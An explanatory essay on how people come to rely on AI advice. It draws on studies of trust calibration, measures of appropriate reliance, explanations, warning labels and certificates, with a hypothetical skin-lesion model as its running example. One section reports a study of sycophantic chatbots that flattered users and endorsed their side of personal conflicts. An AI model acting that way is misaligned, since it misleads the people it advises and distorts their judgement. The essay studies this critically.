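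Their prototype has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring in use. A set of interview questions covers everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects. A scoring guide describes good practice at each stage, and a report template includes recommendations. For the lesion model, an assessor might ask the engineers how they chose the photographs and ask the dermatologists what they do when they disagree with the model. The assessor would then compare the answers with the data and test results.

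The researchers applied the prototype to two real systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems particular to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment matters.

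This evidence is modest. The people who designed the method also carried out both assessments, and the six experts judged how useful it seemed without using it on a system. Nobody knows which problems the assessors missed. Kim and colleagues want larger and longer studies. They did not try to show that better processes lead to better systems, but took this as a widely accepted premise, and ISO/IEC 42001 also depends on it.

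Their definition of "third party" is also looser than usual. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so it could include another department of the same company. Such a department might be competent, but it would share some of the maker's reasons for wanting a good result.

In a stronger trial, researchers would plant known faults in several systems, for example by leaving a group of patients out of the training data. Outside assessors would look for the faults, some with the method and some without, and the researchers could count how many each group found.

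## Whether people's reliance follows the evidence

A dermatologist who uses the lesion model may never read its safety case. She sees a photograph, the word "benign" and perhaps a percentage, and has to decide what to do about the patient. If she would have done the same whatever the model's tests had found, the tests had no effect on her decision.

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and factory operators long before hospitals had such models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called it *misuse* when people rely on automation too much, and *disuse* when they use it too little. They reported that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers do not allow for how rare the danger is. If one lesion in 100 is a cancer, a model that flags 95 per cent of cancers and 5 per cent of harmless lesions will raise about five false alarms for every correct one. A dermatologist who notices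 this may start to ignore all the alarms.

### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. It defines trust as the expectation that something will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Too much trust can do as much harm as too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

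*Calibration* is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. A dermatologist who expects the lesion model to be right 96 times in 100 is well calibrated if that is its true rate. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. If the hospital switched to a model that was right 80 times in 100, and the dermatologist's expectation fell only to 94, her resolution would be poor. *Specificity* is how closely a person's trust matches particular functions of the system and particular times. The dermatologist might trust the model on moles but not on marks under a fingernail, and trust it less on the morning after the hospital changes its cameras.

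An overall accuracy figure can improve the calibration of a clinician's trust in a system, but not the specificity of that trust. She needs results for each type of lesion to make her trust more specific, and someone has to tell her when the system changes.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can observe reliance directly. Trust and reliance are related, though either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is the best choice. Conversely, Lee and See noted that operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

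Questionnaire scores can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others noticed only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See thought that more trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but called for further research.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers had not agreed on a definition of appropriate trust. Many researchers now study behaviour instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that studied behaviour and concluded that people's ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they rely on AI appropriately. A staff survey could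 therefore show that the hospital's dermatologists like the lesion model, but not whether they catch its mistakes.

### Counting the decisions

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and let them change their own. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way.

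Suppose two dermatologists judge the same 100 photographs as benign or malignant. Alone, each is right on 70, while the model is right on 80. They then see the model's answers and give their final ones:

| First answers | Photographs | Dr Adams ends up agreeing with the model | Dr Baker ends up agreeing with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor and model both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
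| Doctor wrong, model right | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All photographs | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct final answers | | 86 | 74 |

Both doctors agree with the model on 90 photographs, and both switch to its answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements. These rates do not reveal that Dr Baker makes 12 more mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that do:

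Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ disagreements in which the advice was correct

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ disagreements in which the first answer was correct

Dr Adams scores 90 per cent (18/20) on AI reliance and 80 per cent (8/10) on self-reliance. Dr Baker scores 60 and 20 per cent. Switching at random in two-thirds of the disagreements would probably have given her more correct answers, about 77 on average.

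*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates what people lose by relying on AI too much or too little overall from what they lose by failing to recognise when it is more likely than they are to be right. The two doctors follow the model equally often, so the difference in their results comes entirely from how well they recognise its mistakes. Dr Baker could get 80 photographs right by always following the model, but to match Dr Adams she would have to learn when not to follow it.

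Both measures leave out the ten photographs on which the doctor and the model were both wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the model or on herself. An older measure, the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with, includes them. Dr Adams over-relies 60 per cent of the time by that measure (12 of 20), although the model's advice led her into only two mistakes. The hospital should still count the other ten, because those patients have the wrong diagnosis.

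A low score does not always mean poor judgement. If the model's mistakes look exactly like its correct answers, the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the doctor or the model. Dr Baker might need better evidence about individual cases more than she needs training.

In many uses of language models, people don't give an answer of their own before seeing the model's. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's replies and measured how much participants' finished work drew on them.

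### Explanations, sources and stated certainty

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, which might help people spot mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

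| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, claimed that most South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People did better with these than with consistent explanations of wrong answers.

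In the top row, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. Participants also saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so the experiment cannot show how many of them changed their minds.

Whether explanations or sources look better depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta, explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent, and sources raised it to 52.6. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right nine times in ten, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63 to 72 per cent, and sources only to 69. Explanations would do better because people would follow a good system more often, but people would also catch fewer of its mistakes, which a hospital would not notice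 if it looked only at overall accuracy.

An AI system can also show how certain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Participants were more confident in their own decisions, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. The type of explanation affected neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The extra confidence is appropriate only if the AI is right more often when it is more certain.

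Advice can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that self-confidence rose more among people randomly assigned to receive AI advice. In another experiment, where people chose whether to see the advice, self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. The effect of advice may therefore depend on whether people asked for it.

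Raees and Papangelis list some methods that improved reliance, including second opinions and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect in the experiment they cite. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so these results are a weak guide to what would work in a hospital.

### Labels and certificates

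Some proposed laws would require chatbots to carry warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also stated that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

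The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, while the plain AI label had no detectable effect on trust. None of the labels detectably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's view of the AI without reducing its influence, but their figures support this less firmly than the title suggests. The two sycophancy warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. Given the uncertainty around those estimates, the reductions could be as large as about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect that interested them. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had small effects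 on trust and, at most, small effects on influence. The experiment also measured what people said they would do about the conflict, not what they did.

A label can also change trust when the content stays the same. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave their highest trust ratings to health information written by a language model but labelled as human, and their lowest to human writing labelled as AI.

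Certificates and proofs should be more informative than a label. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser. The others had an automated one that came with either no information about its quality, a certificate from TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), or a statement that a mathematical proof had verified it.

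| Automated adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding it (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Only the differences in people's sense of understanding were statistically significant. This is strange, because knowing that a proof exists gives people very little information about how an adviser chooses investments. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, which is suggestive, but individual investments varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. People who trusted their adviser more invested more, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts.

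These people may not have ignored good evidence. The description of the certified adviser included a warning that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. The proof was about whether the adviser took account of a client's preferences, not whether it made money. So a careful reader might have invested the same amount in every case.

Participants then read that after five years their adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent a year. The result affected their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had, even though the story attributed it partly to the market and a single result like this is fairly weak evidence about the adviser.

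People can also take a seal as evidence for something it doesn't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for the security and business practices of online shops, in which shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. More recent studies have had mixed results on whether labels for AI raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions one possible explanation, that labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and do little for systems they already trust very much or very little.

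### Signals that adjust trust

Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, use "assurance" to mean any property or behaviour of an AI system that raises or lowers its user's trust, rather than evidence about the system. They call tests and proofs "hard" assurances and observe that these often mean little to users. They study "soft" assurances, the signals a system gives while someone is using it.

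An earlier version of the paper, *I can assure you […] that it’s going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017), describes an unmanned vehicle trying to escape a pursuer along a road network. Its human operator does not know in detail how it makes decisions. The vehicle could display its chance of escaping, or a warning that the mission was not going to plan, and the operator could then make it drive more cautiously or reject its route.

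One objection is that such signals can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Under this definition, a professional-looking screen or a confident tone counts as an assurance if users respond to it, and a supplier might find it cheaper to improve the screen than the model.

Israelsen and Ahmed want signals to steer people away from both misuse and disuse, so a good signal must sometimes lower trust. They also recommend trying to change what users do rather than how much trust they report. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it. Their advice is sensible for an honest designer, but a supplier still has a reason to prefer signals that only raise trust.

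The hospital can check the signals itself. If the lesion model displays "95 per cent certain" on 1,000 photographs, about 950 of its answers should be right. If only 800 are right, the display encourages misuse. The hospital could also secretly substitute a worse model in a trial, as in the test for warranted trust, and see whether the displayed certainty falls.

Tausch and colleagues mention a theory that people have evolved to favour signals that take a lot of effort or resources to produce, because these are harder to fake. A mathematical proof takes a lot of effort, so it should be a good signal. But a badge reading "formally verified" takes almost no effort to produce, and a customer who sees only the badge cannot tell whether there is a proof behind it.

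### Months of use and other people's rules

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online volunteers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI system. Few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time. An experiment with eight questions cannot show how a dermatologist's reliance would change over a year in which she sees thousands of the model's answers. She might stop checking them because they are nearly always right, or she might learn which lesions the model tends to get wrong.

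Some researchers are starting to study people over longer periods. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a test of over-reliance for a longitudinal study of personalised language models. Participants list unusual uses for a paperclip and are promised a small payment for each plausible one. An AI assistant offers 20 suggestions, ten of them impossible, and the researchers count how many of the impossible ones each person submits. Repeating a test like this could show whether people become less careful over time, though they may be more careful when the stakes are higher, such as when treating a patient.

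The experiments also let participants choose whether to follow the AI, and Parasuraman and Riley likewise defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. But a hospital manager might require every dermatologist to use the lesion model, allow two minutes for each patient, and demand a written reason for every disagreement. Dr Baker might then go along with the model because she has no time to object, and training her to spot its mistakes would change little. Parasuraman and Riley called it *abuse* when designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without enough thought for how it will affect people's performance. They warned that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

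In such a hospital, how the managers respond to the evidence may matter more than how the dermatologists do. None of these experiments tested how a purchasing committee reacts to an audit report, or whether it changes the rules for staff when a new test reveals a weakness.

The hospital could at least measure its own staff's reliance. For a random sample of patients, dermatologists would record one diagnosis before seeing the model's answer and another afterwards. The hospital would later compare both with what the patient turned out to have. It would also need to follow up the patients it sent home.
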